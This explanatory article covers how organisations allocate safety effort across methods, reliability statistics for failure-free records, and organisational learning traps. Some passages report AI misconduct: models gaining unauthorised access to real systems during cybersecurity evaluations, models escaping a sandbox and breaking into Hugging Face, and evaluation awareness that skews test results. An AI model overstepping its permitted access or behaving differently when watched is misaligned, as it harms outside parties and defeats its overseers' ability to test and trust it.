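# How organisations allocate safety and testing effort across methods after repeated success

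## How safety effort is divided among methods

Organisations that run hazardous or complex systems usually protect them with several methods at once. A method is a distinct way of preventing failures or finding them before they do harm, such as an inspection, a physical barrier, a training course or a test. The allocation of safety effort is how an organisation divides a limited budget of people, money, computing and time among these methods. Managers revise the allocation as they learn, and much of what they learn comes from the record of which methods were in use while nothing went wrong. A run of successes can mislead them into putting too much effort into the methods that appear to have produced it and too little into the others.

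Military and civil organisations have long had to decide how to divide safety effort among methods. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem because they apply many new methods to a system that changes every few months.

### The methods of an AI developer

Before the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it tested the model's safeguards and its honesty, carried out a broad assessment of its alignment, ran the dangerous-capability evaluations that company policy requires, and tried out interpretability tools as a practical aid. A developer in this position can spend its effort on at least seven methods:

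- Alignment training shapes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend, using what Anthropic's *Alignment* page calls "methods, environments, and datasets" built for the purpose.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a model or its surroundings, by people or by other models, to find weaknesses before an adversary does.
- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, and so inform the decision to release it or to continue training.
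- Alignment assessments look for unwanted conduct in the finished model, such as deception, sabotage or reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task without doing the task).
- Interpretability turns the numbers inside a model into concepts that a person can read.
- Monitoring follows what a running model does, and where possible how it reasons, so that staff or software can step in.
- Containment keeps a system under test from reaching anything outside the test environment, usually by means of a sandbox, an isolated space in which the model's code runs.

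Other lists divide the field differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts research into eleven approaches, while Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has four headings: security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

All of these methods draw on the same engineers, computers and time before launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one of the few published estimates of how much a method uses. It estimates that the company's new monitoring system needs compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than train them. The document also shows that one method can delay another. After OpenAI raised its containment standard, many research workloads had to stop until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI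 prioritised safety and alignment workloads, which means that some alignment research was also waiting for better containment.

### The best division of a fixed budget

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_k be the effort spent on each of k methods, B the total budget, and R the risk that remains. The organisation wants to

minimise R(x₁, x₂, …, x_k), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k = B.

A method's marginal risk reduction is the fall in risk from the next unit of effort spent on it. Suppose the last unit spent on red-teaming lowers risk by less than one more unit of containment would. Moving that unit to containment then lowers total risk without increasing total effort. The same reasoning applies to every pair of methods, so a division of effort is best only when the last unit spent on each funded method reduces risk by the same amount. For any method that receives no effort under the best division, the first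 unit would reduce risk by less than that amount.

This rule assumes diminishing returns, where each additional unit of spending on a method achieves less than the one before. Some safety work doesn't follow this pattern. A sandbox with one open route to the internet provides very little containment, so nearly all the benefit may come from the second half of the money spent on it. A manager who considered only the next unit of spending would never start such work, so managers have to compare whole projects.

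This example has three methods, eight units of effort to divide among them, and a risk of 100 points before any effort is made. The invented figures below show how many points each successive unit of effort on a method removes. For simplicity, the effect of a unit on one method does not depend on the effort put into the others.

| Unit spent on the method | Alignment training | Containment | Red-teaming |
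|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixth | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Seventh | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Eighth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best division gives five units of effort to alignment training, two to containment and one to red-teaming. The last unit spent on each method removes 6 points of risk, and 15 points remain. A nearly even split of three, three and two units would leave 25 points.

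If the company puts seven units into alignment training, one into containment and none into red-teaming, the remaining risk is 22 points. The sixth and seventh units of alignment training removed 3 and 2 points, while a second unit of containment and a first unit of red-teaming would have removed 6 each. The company has overinvested in alignment training, meaning that it spent units there that would have reduced risk more if spent on another method. A method's share of the budget is not enough to determine whether a company has overinvested in it. In this example, the uneven split even leaves slightly less risk than an even split does.

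The right division also depends on the stage of development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access in deployment. A developer could therefore be right to put most of its effort into containment during training and still need to change that division after release.

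Companies do not publish anything like the table, and probably could not fill one in. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* comes closest to stating a rule, committing the company to address each risk according to its impact and how much the company can affect it now. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it does not tell a manager when to stop working on one, because additional effort may do little to reduce even a large and tractable risk.

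### Past results and the next unit

In the example, suppose the company has spent six of its eight units, five on alignment training and one on containment. Alignment training has removed 63 points, or 12.6 per unit, and containment has removed 10 with its one unit. Red-teaming has no record because it has received no units. A manager who ranks the methods by past results will give the next unit to alignment training, where it removes 3 points, although it would remove 6 if spent on either of the other methods. The manager has read the record correctly but chosen badly, because past results show the average effect of the units already spent, and the best choice depends on the effect of the next one.

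A real manager has a harder task, because the columns are unknown and spending on a method is one of the main ways to find out what it can do. The standard terms for this problem come from the organisation theorist James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation means refining and using what an organisation already knows to work, and exploration means searching for and trying what it does not. An AI company exploits when it improves a training technique that it has used on five earlier models, and explores when it builds its first test of how hundreds of AI agents behave together.

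Exploration and exploitation "compete for scarce resources", in March's phrase, and exploitation has the advantage because its returns are more certain, arrive sooner and are felt closer to the people who did the work. Practice then makes the familiar method still more rewarding. An organisation can fall into a competency trap, becoming so good at an inferior activity that it never takes up a better one. March also warned against only exploring, because organisations that do so put resources into experiments but gain few of the benefits, since they never become good at anything they discover.

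Overinvestment is harder to define when testing is exploratory. An organisation's first spending on red-teaming might remove no risk this year but reveal a weakness that redirects its spending for the next three years. A fair comparison between methods has to count the later reduction in risk, which nobody can measure when the budget is set. Some of the spending that looks wasteful is therefore needed to find weaknesses, and an organisation that skips it can look efficient because its weaknesses have not been found.

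Over time, an organisation develops a doctrine, a settled view of which methods work, and builds it into budgets, training and equipment. The term comes from the armed forces, but any organisation may need a doctrine so that its people can act without reopening every question. AI developers are now writing theirs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and recommend heavy investment in sandboxes. Once auditors and managers work from such a document, funding is easier to justify for the methods it names than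 for those it omits. OpenAI expects to revise the guidelines as it learns, and a good deal depends on whether it does so after years without serious incidents as well as after years with them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion that success misdirects safety effort is really three claims.

One claim is that, after repeated success, organisations shift effort towards the method they credit for it. Comparing budgets or staffing before and after a run of successes could confirm this. Such a shift would not in itself show a mistake, because it is reasonable to move effort towards methods with good results, provided those results reflect how well the methods work.

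The second claim is that the shift is larger than the evidence warrants. Testing it requires a standard for how much a given number of successes should change a reasonable person's mind. This is partly a matter of statistics, since a short run without failures is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. The test must also avoid hindsight, because the claim concerns the company's judgement and not only the outcome. A company may judge the available evidence well and still put a unit in the wrong place, by the definition above.

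The third claim is that unrepresentative tests enlarge the error. A representative test contains cases in the same proportions, and under the same conditions, as real use. Suppose a method fails once in 100 cases under the conditions a company tests and once in five under conditions it leaves out. If the omitted conditions make up a tenth of real use, the true failure rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the rate in the tests, and the company will overestimate the method's reliability. Tests harsher than real use would make a method look worse than it is and could lead the company to underfund it, so the claim holds only where tests overstate the reliability of the method the organisation already favours.

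Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is an unusual difficulty in testing AI. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results do not represent its usual behaviour, however carefully the developer chose the cases. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should therefore track whether models detect tests and set thresholds that would block further progress.

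In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets. The case supports one part of the third claim, that tests can leave out the conditions that matter. Anthropic's admission does not establish whether the earlier, cleaner results had drawn effort away from other methods.

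### Why the claims are hard to test

The most basic obstacle to measuring how safety effort is divided is that organisations rarely publish what they spend on each method. OpenAI's 20% figure is a share only of the computing being monitored, and the company did not disclose how much of its total computing that was, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders therefore rely on proxies, such as counts of published papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed 31 of them as work on improving human feedback in training. They warned that the count leaves out unpublished research, which companies may withhold for commercial or security reasons. Paper counts also measure effort poorly, since one paper may take a month and another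 two years.

The study also suggests a competing explanation for this concentration. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful to customers. A company might therefore put a lot of effort into it to improve the product, even if past safety successes had no influence on the decision.

The staffing and safety changes reported at Anthropic and OpenAI similarly provide little evidence for or against the first claim, because none was a response to a run of successes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026, before it knew of its models' intrusions. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company later reassigned more than 100 further employees to safety projects, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any incident had prompted the decision.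 OpenAI's tightening in the summer did follow an incident, in which models under test escaped a sandbox and broke into the code-hosting company Hugging Face.

Successful prevention is easier to see with some safety methods than with others. A monitoring system produces alerts that people can count, but when alignment training works, the model never attempts the harmful act and the log stays empty. An empty log can also mean that monitoring missed something. In a September 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, noted that by the company's account the earliest intrusion took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anyone who reviewed the programme in June would have counted the period since April as a success.

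Organisations may credit the wrong method even when they know the result. Developers layer protections so that one catches what another misses. When no harm follows, the outcome alone doesn't show which layer prevented it, or whether there was any harm to prevent. Failures are no easier to attribute to one method. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of the intrusions to a misconfigured test environment that gave the models internet access. It attributes the episode as a whole to a failure of operational security and to two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Sound containment would probably have stopped those three intrusions, and better alignment training might have stopped them too, so a manager deciding where to assign the next engineer could have drawn either lesson.

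## What a run of successes shows about risk

A record without failures puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. The limit depends on the number of trials, and it is valid only if the trials are independent (the result of one does not change the odds of the next) and representative of real use. Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear software have studied this arithmetic closely because they often have to judge systems that have never failed.

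### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and it passes n independent trials in a row. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so an assessor can reject every value of p that would have given the run a probability below 5%. The largest value that remains solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

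p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an assessor who sees 300 independent passes and no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This is an upper bound, not an estimate. A system that fails on average once in 150 trials would still pass 300 in a row about 13% of the time, so the run does not distinguish it from a system that never fails.

After a run of passes with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of passes, so halving the bound takes twice as many passes. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 1% takes about 460 passes instead of 300.

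### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked a different question, which was how likely the next trial is to succeed. He represented ignorance by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior. Averaging over all values of p, the probability that the next m trials all succeed, after n successes in n trials, is

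(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If every success rate is considered equally likely beforehand, then after n successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. The probability that the next n + 1 trials all succeed is one half.

| Passes so far, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Laplace's chance that the next trial fails | Chance of passing as many trials again |
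|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14% | 55% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% | 51% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.03% | 50% |

The second column uses the exact equation because the approximation 3/n is poor for very short runs. Laplace's figure is about a third of the upper bound in most rows because it is an average over the possible failure rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls this kind of estimate a common approach in safety work.

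A uniform prior on the failure rate is pessimistic because it gives a 99% probability to rates above 1%, which few engineers would expect of a carefully built product. But for a new method that has been used only a few times, there may be little evidence to support a more optimistic prior.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied Laplace's rule to a development method that has succeeded every time. After five successful products, the rule gives a one in seven chance that the sixth will fall short. They thought this estimate was probably too optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in an important way and engineers have no agreed measure of similarity between software projects. An AI developer that has used the same alignment training on five models has only five results for the method, even if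 each model has passed many thousands of tests.

### Claims of very low failure rates

Some systems have to be much safer than any feasible test can show. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider such a target unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

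To see what testing could contribute, they considered software that had run for t₀ hours without failing. If the assessor starts from ignorance, treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running as long again without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a million more is about 0.1%.

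An assessor with good reasons for confidence before the test can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then rests mostly on those reasons. In one example, an assessor sees software run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running another million hours without one. The assessor had to start with a belief of 46% to reach that conclusion, so the test added four percentage points.

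Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar conclusion at NASA by calculating how long a test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails, on average, about once every ten billion hours. Testers would need more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Because such systems are expensive, test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

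Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the required testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in failure rates from an experimental program and found that the program would need 23 corrections to meet the airliner standard. Finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. They also warned about faults that make separately written programs fail together. If such a joint failure occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

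Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system show diminishing returns from testing at more ordinary levels of reliability. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. So a test method that found many faults last year may find few next year, even if many remain.

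In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their earlier main conclusion still held. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, and confidence then depended more on whether the test equipment was sound and on the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct.

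### Worst-case bounds

Assessors rarely know enough to specify a complete prior, but they usually know more than Laplace's prior assumes. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise developed largely for safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The calculation then finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

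Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much conservative assumptions can increase the testing needed to support a claim. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 passes give 99% confidence that a system will also handle its next 46 demands. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst case within each range. This raised the number of passes needed for the same claim to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges' boundaries. The worst case puts most of the probability on failure rates low enough for the system to pass the tests but high enough that it could fail on the demands that follow.

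Even without this extra caution, one failure during testing roughly doubles the total number of trials needed under a uniform prior, from 4,602 to 9,229. A team that repairs the fault and restarts its count at zero would stop testing much sooner. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

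### Conditions that the tests leave out

More trials improve these bounds only if the trials are representative. If the tests cover every class of demand but in the wrong proportions, an assessor may be able to correct for the mismatch. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives a bound for tests whose proportions differ from those of real use. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop) adjusts a bound according to how often each part of a program runs under a new pattern of use.

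The position is worse when the tests omit a class altogether. Let w be the share of real use that is of a kind never tested, and let q be the failure rate there. The tests limit the failure rate only in the remaining share, 1 − w, so the upper bound on the overall rate becomes

(1 − w)(3/n) + wq.

The tests give no information about q, the failure rate in untested conditions. Suppose a system has passed 3,000 tests and 5% of its real use is of an untested kind. The rule of three alone would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Including the untested use changes the bound to 0.095% plus 5% of q, which is about 0.15% if q is 1% and about 0.6% if q is 10%. If nobody can rule out that the system always fails in the untested conditions, the bound is 5.1%, or 51 times the figure from the tests.

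Further tests are therefore more useful in the untested conditions. Another 27,000 passes of the familiar kind would lower the worst-case bound only from 5.1% to 5.01%, while 60 passes in the untested conditions would limit q to about 5% and lower the overall bound to about 0.35%. The 0.35% bound holds with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%, because either of the two bounds it combines could be wrong.

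A clean record can therefore be a reason to test under other conditions. The 3,000 passes show that little risk is likely to remain in the tested conditions. Most of the uncertainty is in the other 5% of use, where the organisation has no successes to cite when it asks for money. Concentrating on the familiar tests would still be justified if w were tiny, or if there were good independent reasons to believe q was low.

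In practice, w is hard to estimate. An organisation can count the tests it has run, but it may not know which conditions it has failed to imagine. With an AI model, evaluation awareness could push w close to 100%.

### Passes that share a blind spot

Even tests drawn from the right conditions may not provide independent evidence. If a flawed system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Now suppose that all ten tests use the same scoring program, and there is a 90% chance that the program cannot detect the flaw. If it misses the flaw once, it misses it every time, so the chance of ten passes is still 0.9, and ten passes are no stronger evidence than one.

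Repeated passes are weaker evidence that a system is sound when the tests share a blind spot. Suppose an assessor begins with a 50% belief that the system is flawed, a sound system always passes, and a flawed one has a 90% chance of passing each test. Ten independent passes reduce that belief to 26%. If the tests share a blind spot, so that they all miss the flaw or all catch it, ten passes reduce the belief only to 47%, and more passes don't reduce it further.

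Assessors usually do not know whether their tests share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do. A flawed system would almost certainly have failed at least one of 100 independent tests, but after 100 passes an assessor should still put the chance of a flaw at about 8%, because the tests may all miss it. More passes would barely lower that figure. Almost all the remaining doubt is about the tests themselves, so a day spent checking the scoring program would be more useful than another hundred runs.

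Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model in which the result of one test can influence the next. In the extreme case, where one failure always leads to another, the probability of a run without failures does not depend on the number of tests. A system that fails more often than its target of one in 10,000 demands could then be almost certain to pass every test. Salako and Zhao name two possible causes: tests that are easier than the demands of real use, and a test oracle (the check on whether each test passed) that does not detect failures.

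They also found that more passes can eventually weaken a cautious assessor's confidence. In their examples, assessors thought there was a 5% chance that test results tend to repeat. As passes accumulated, their worst-case confidence that the system met its target rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. It fell because the assessors had assumed that any system fails at least occasionally, so as the run grew longer, the most plausible explanation became that the tests could not reveal failures.

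The fall depends on that assumption, and it does not mean that an engineer should normally lose confidence after a long clean run. A system with no relevant faults would also pass every test, and an assessor may have good reason to think this system has none. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing for that possibility brings the cautious and ordinary calculations much closer together.

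### When a long record is strong evidence

These limits are most severe for short tests and extreme claims. Some systems have records much longer than any test programme. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320 series aircraft had already flown more than 62 million times. If a particular type of failure had never occurred in that many independent flights, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 20 million flights.

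According to the same work, such a record can begin once regulators have enough evidence at certification to be confident in an aircraft type's first six months or so, when only a few aircraft will be flying. They do not need to predict safe operation for the type's whole life at that stage. If those months pass without failure, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet, so confidence grows along with exposure.

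Predicting future success from past success works much better if careful design and analysis already give good reason to believe that the system has no relevant faults. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* sets out how to combine evidence that a system is fault-free with evidence about its failure rate. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the system, a failure-free period gives a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. If the assessor was already 90% sure that the system was fault-free, a worst-case formula given by Salako and Muhammad puts the chance at 97% or more. If the next period is only a tenth as long as the first, the chance is at least 99.6% for this assessor, compared with about 91% for one who started with no knowledge.

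Stable conditions are as important as the length of the record. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives the example of self-driving machines with limited tasks in protected places, such as a crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine. These are easier to assess because their surroundings are simpler and there is less pressure to change the machines quickly. If such a system has a long record, reliable failure detection and an unchanged pattern of use, an organisation can be right to keep most of its effort in its existing methods. But the organisation earned that record with all its protections in place, so the record is weak evidence that it could safely remove one of them.

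A record of success keeps some of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new operating environment. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment and none from the old one, worst-case confidence in the safety claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to about 89.9%. A longer history in the old environment cannot raise it further, because the limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs.

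Changes to the system itself raise the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a series of small improvements could justify great confidence if each version stayed in use long enough to build a convincing record. They doubted this would work for complex software, where a repair can introduce a new fault. AI developers that release a substantially different model every few months have even less reason to rely on the successes of earlier models, because each model has little time to build its own record.

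## Why organisations keep funding what has worked

People who run organisations tend to repeat what they were doing when results were good. They get better at it with practice, which improves results and gives them more reason to continue. Organisation theorists have described several ways this can lead organisations to favour an inferior method, even when every manager responds sensibly to the results. Most of their evidence comes from firms choosing products and technologies, so it bears on safety spending only indirectly.

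### From success to funding

Imagine a chemical plant that prevents leaks mainly by training its operators and also has a small programme to install automatic shut-off valves. A year passes without a leak. The managers credit the training, because it is the larger programme and the one they know best. They expand it in the next budget, and the instructors use the extra staff and practice to improve their courses. The valve programme still has only two engineers, and its first valves sometimes close for no reason. When the managers compare the programmes a year later, training looks better than before and the valves look worse.

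None of these decisions is foolish, but the managers may have wrongly credited training with the clean year and misjudged the methods by comparing a practised one with an unpractised one.

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, explain how the second mistake can become permanent. An organisation learns which method to use while it is also getting better at using each one, so its results with a method depend on both the method's potential and how much the organisation has practised it. A competency trap forms when good results with an inferior method lead the organisation to keep practising that method, and it never uses the better one enough to get good results from it.

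Learning curves show roughly how large this handicap can be. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly C₁n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe and a is a constant. Suppose two testing methods follow the same kind of curve, with a = 0.3. Method A takes 100 hours to find a serious fault the first time and method B takes 80, so B takes 20% less time at any given level of practice. If the organisation has already used A 30 times, the next use of A takes about 36 hours, while the first use of B takes 80.

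If an organisation switched to B, the 28th use would be the first to take less time than it would have taken with A. It would need about 115 uses to recover the hours lost before then. If it expects to run only 50 more tests, it should stay with A. If it expects to run several hundred, rejecting B because the first trial was slow would be a serious mistake.

According to Levitt and March, competency traps are most harmful when newer methods are better than older ones, because the organisation has had more time to practise the older ones. Organisations usually escape the trap when the newer method is far better. Those that choose quickly among methods are more likely to settle on a poor one, but those that quickly become good at a new method are less likely to reject it too soon.

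### Credit for good luck

The managers' other mistake was to credit training with a result it may not have caused. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that experience has taught them something but are wrong about what caused the outcome. It often happens when success depends little on what people do. In very good times, or when targets are low, only an exceptionally bad method leads to failure. The organisation then becomes committed to whatever it happened to be doing early on.

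In safety work, it is especially easy to credit a method that does nothing, because serious accidents can be rare even where protection is poor. Suppose that 2% of a company's product launches would cause an accident if it took no precautions. One method halves that risk and another does nothing. The chance of 20 launches without an accident is 82% with the useful method and 67% with the useless one. A company that credits its method after every accident-free run of 20 launches would therefore credit the useless method about two times in three.

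An accident can lead an organisation to spend more on the method that failed to prevent it. This can happen because leaders tend to attribute successes to their own actions and failures to other people or outside forces, and supporters of a policy often take its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. Sometimes the supporters are right, since a half-finished barrier may fail where a finished one would have held, but supporters can make the same argument for a method that will never work.

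### March's two models

In his 1991 paper, March built two simple models of how organisations learn. The first simulates an organisation with 50 members and an official code of beliefs. Reality consists of 30 yes-or-no questions. Members start with random answers, or none, and the code starts blank. Two things then happen in each period:

- Where the code has an answer, each member who disagrees with it adopts it with probability p₁.
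- On each question, the code tends to move towards the majority view among members who know more than the code contains. If k more of them disagree with the code than agree, it stays unchanged with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ.

For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the code has a one in eight chance of staying unchanged. Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the beliefs of better-informed members enter the code and other members then adopt the code.

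In March's model, everyone eventually agrees, whether or not the beliefs they share are right. March ran each setting 80 times and found that final knowledge was highest when members adopted the organisation's code of shared beliefs slowly and the code changed quickly. When members adopt the code quickly, they give up correct minority views before those views can enter it. A mix of fast and slow learners also ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average speed of adoption.

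Agreement does more damage when reality changes. March gave each correct answer a 2% chance of reversing in each period. With no staff turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then declined until it was no better than chance, because once all members held the same beliefs, they could no longer correct it. The decline did not happen when each member had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of their unusual beliefs were right.

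In a safety organisation, the code corresponds to doctrine. Quick and thorough training in the doctrine raises most people's knowledge at first, but it also removes disagreement that could have improved the doctrine. In the model, the better-informed members can always be identified, which is optimistic. After years without an accident, a real organisation may have little evidence of which engineers are better informed.

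March's second model concerns organisations that compete to be the best. Each organisation's performance is a random draw from a distribution with a certain average and variability. A higher average is always an advantage against a single rival, but variability becomes more valuable as the number of rivals grows, because only an unusually good result will beat them all. Practice usually raises the average and reduces variability, so an organisation can improve steadily at a familiar method while becoming less likely to finish first.

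The effect of variability reverses when the aim is to avoid finishing last. Most safety work resembles this kind of contest, since one disaster can outweigh many years of slightly better results. That is a good reason to rely on familiar methods in live operation and to try new ones where failure does little harm. It isn't a reason to favour familiar methods during testing, when a surprising result may be what the organisation needs.

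### Missing failures

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, describe how learning from experience leads organisations to neglect the long run, effects beyond their immediate surroundings, and failures. The neglect of failures is the most relevant to safety. As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often and become more confident, and they may carry that confidence into situations where their experience is a poor guide.

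Their example of experience teaching the wrong lesson is nuclear safety. Major nuclear disasters are so rare that most engineers never see one, so most people in the field will probably come to overestimate how safe they can make a plant. Scientists looking for major discoveries may make the opposite mistake and underestimate their chances. In both cases, people learn accurately from what usually happens, but the rare event matters most.

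Promotion adds to this overconfidence. Organisations promote people whose projects succeeded, and these people will, on average, have had better luck than they should expect in future. The people who set safety budgets are therefore likely to have seen fewer failures than a typical employee. They will also tend to attribute their record to ability, and so underestimate the risks they are taking.

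Successful repairs can also hide a problem. If operating staff keep adjusting to a policy's weaknesses, senior managers face less pressure to change it. At the chemical plant, the instructors might add a new lesson after each minor spill. Each lesson may help, but it also makes people less likely to ask whether a valve would have prevented all the spills.

Levinthal and March call the overall pattern a success trap, in which exploitation drives out exploration. They also describe a failure trap, in which organisations abandon one new idea after another. This happens because most new ideas are bad, good ones often perform poorly until people have practised them, and expectations fall slowly after disappointments. An organisation in a failure trap may move money from an established safety method to a succession of new ones. Levinthal and March think the success trap is more common.

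Exploration can also benefit firms that did not pay for it. A firm that tries a new method bears the loss if it fails, while its competitors can copy it if it succeeds. Each firm may then do best by waiting for others to experiment, which leaves the industry with too little experimentation. Waiting can be a sound decision for an individual firm, so low spending on exploration does not by itself show that the firm's managers have fallen into a trap.

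### The hot stove effect

A method can also lose its funding because of one unlucky result. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so they discover when they have overestimated a method but get no further evidence about one they have underestimated.

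Suppose method A succeeds 70% of the time and method B succeeds 80% of the time. A company tries each once and drops a method if it fails while the other succeeds.

| Result of one trial each | Probability | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 56% | Keep both |
| B succeeds, A fails | 24% | Drop A |
| A succeeds, B fails | 14% | Drop B |
| Both fail | 6% | Keep both |

B fails 20% of the time and A succeeds 70% of the time, so after one comparison there is a 14% chance that the company drops B, the better method. If it repeats the comparison until it drops one method, it drops B about 37% of the time. The manager who made the decision would never learn of the mistake, because A would still succeed 70% of the time and nobody would be using B.

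A few more trials don't solve the problem. If the company tries each method three times and drops the one with fewer successes, it drops B 21% of the time. This is higher than 14% because ties are less common, so the company drops one of the methods more often. About a third of those decisions are wrong. With 100 trials of each method, the company drops B only about 4% of the time.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when people use an apparently inferior option less often instead of abandoning it. Suppose the company tries B once, then runs nine more trials after a success or one more after a failure. If it estimates B's success rate from all its trials, the estimate will average 73.6%, although the true rate is 80%. If it had stopped after a failed first trial, the estimate would have averaged 65.6%. Cutting the budget of a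 disappointing method therefore reduces the bias compared with ending the method, but does not remove it.

Denrell also showed that most learners who correctly revise their beliefs using Bayesian statistics will underestimate an option's value. Better analysis cannot correct this, because the evidence they need was never collected.

Denrell and March found that the effect is strongest against risky and novel options. A new testing method is often both. Its first results vary widely, and managers may disagree about what counts as success. If a red team finds nothing in its first month, one manager may conclude that the system is safe and another that the red team is a waste of money. Either could then stop funding it.

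People can reduce the bias by adjusting their views more slowly or less precisely, or by remembering past results less reliably. Each of these makes them more willing to return to an option that disappointed them once. It also makes them more likely to persist with options that really are bad, which Denrell and March describe as a drawback.

### Near misses

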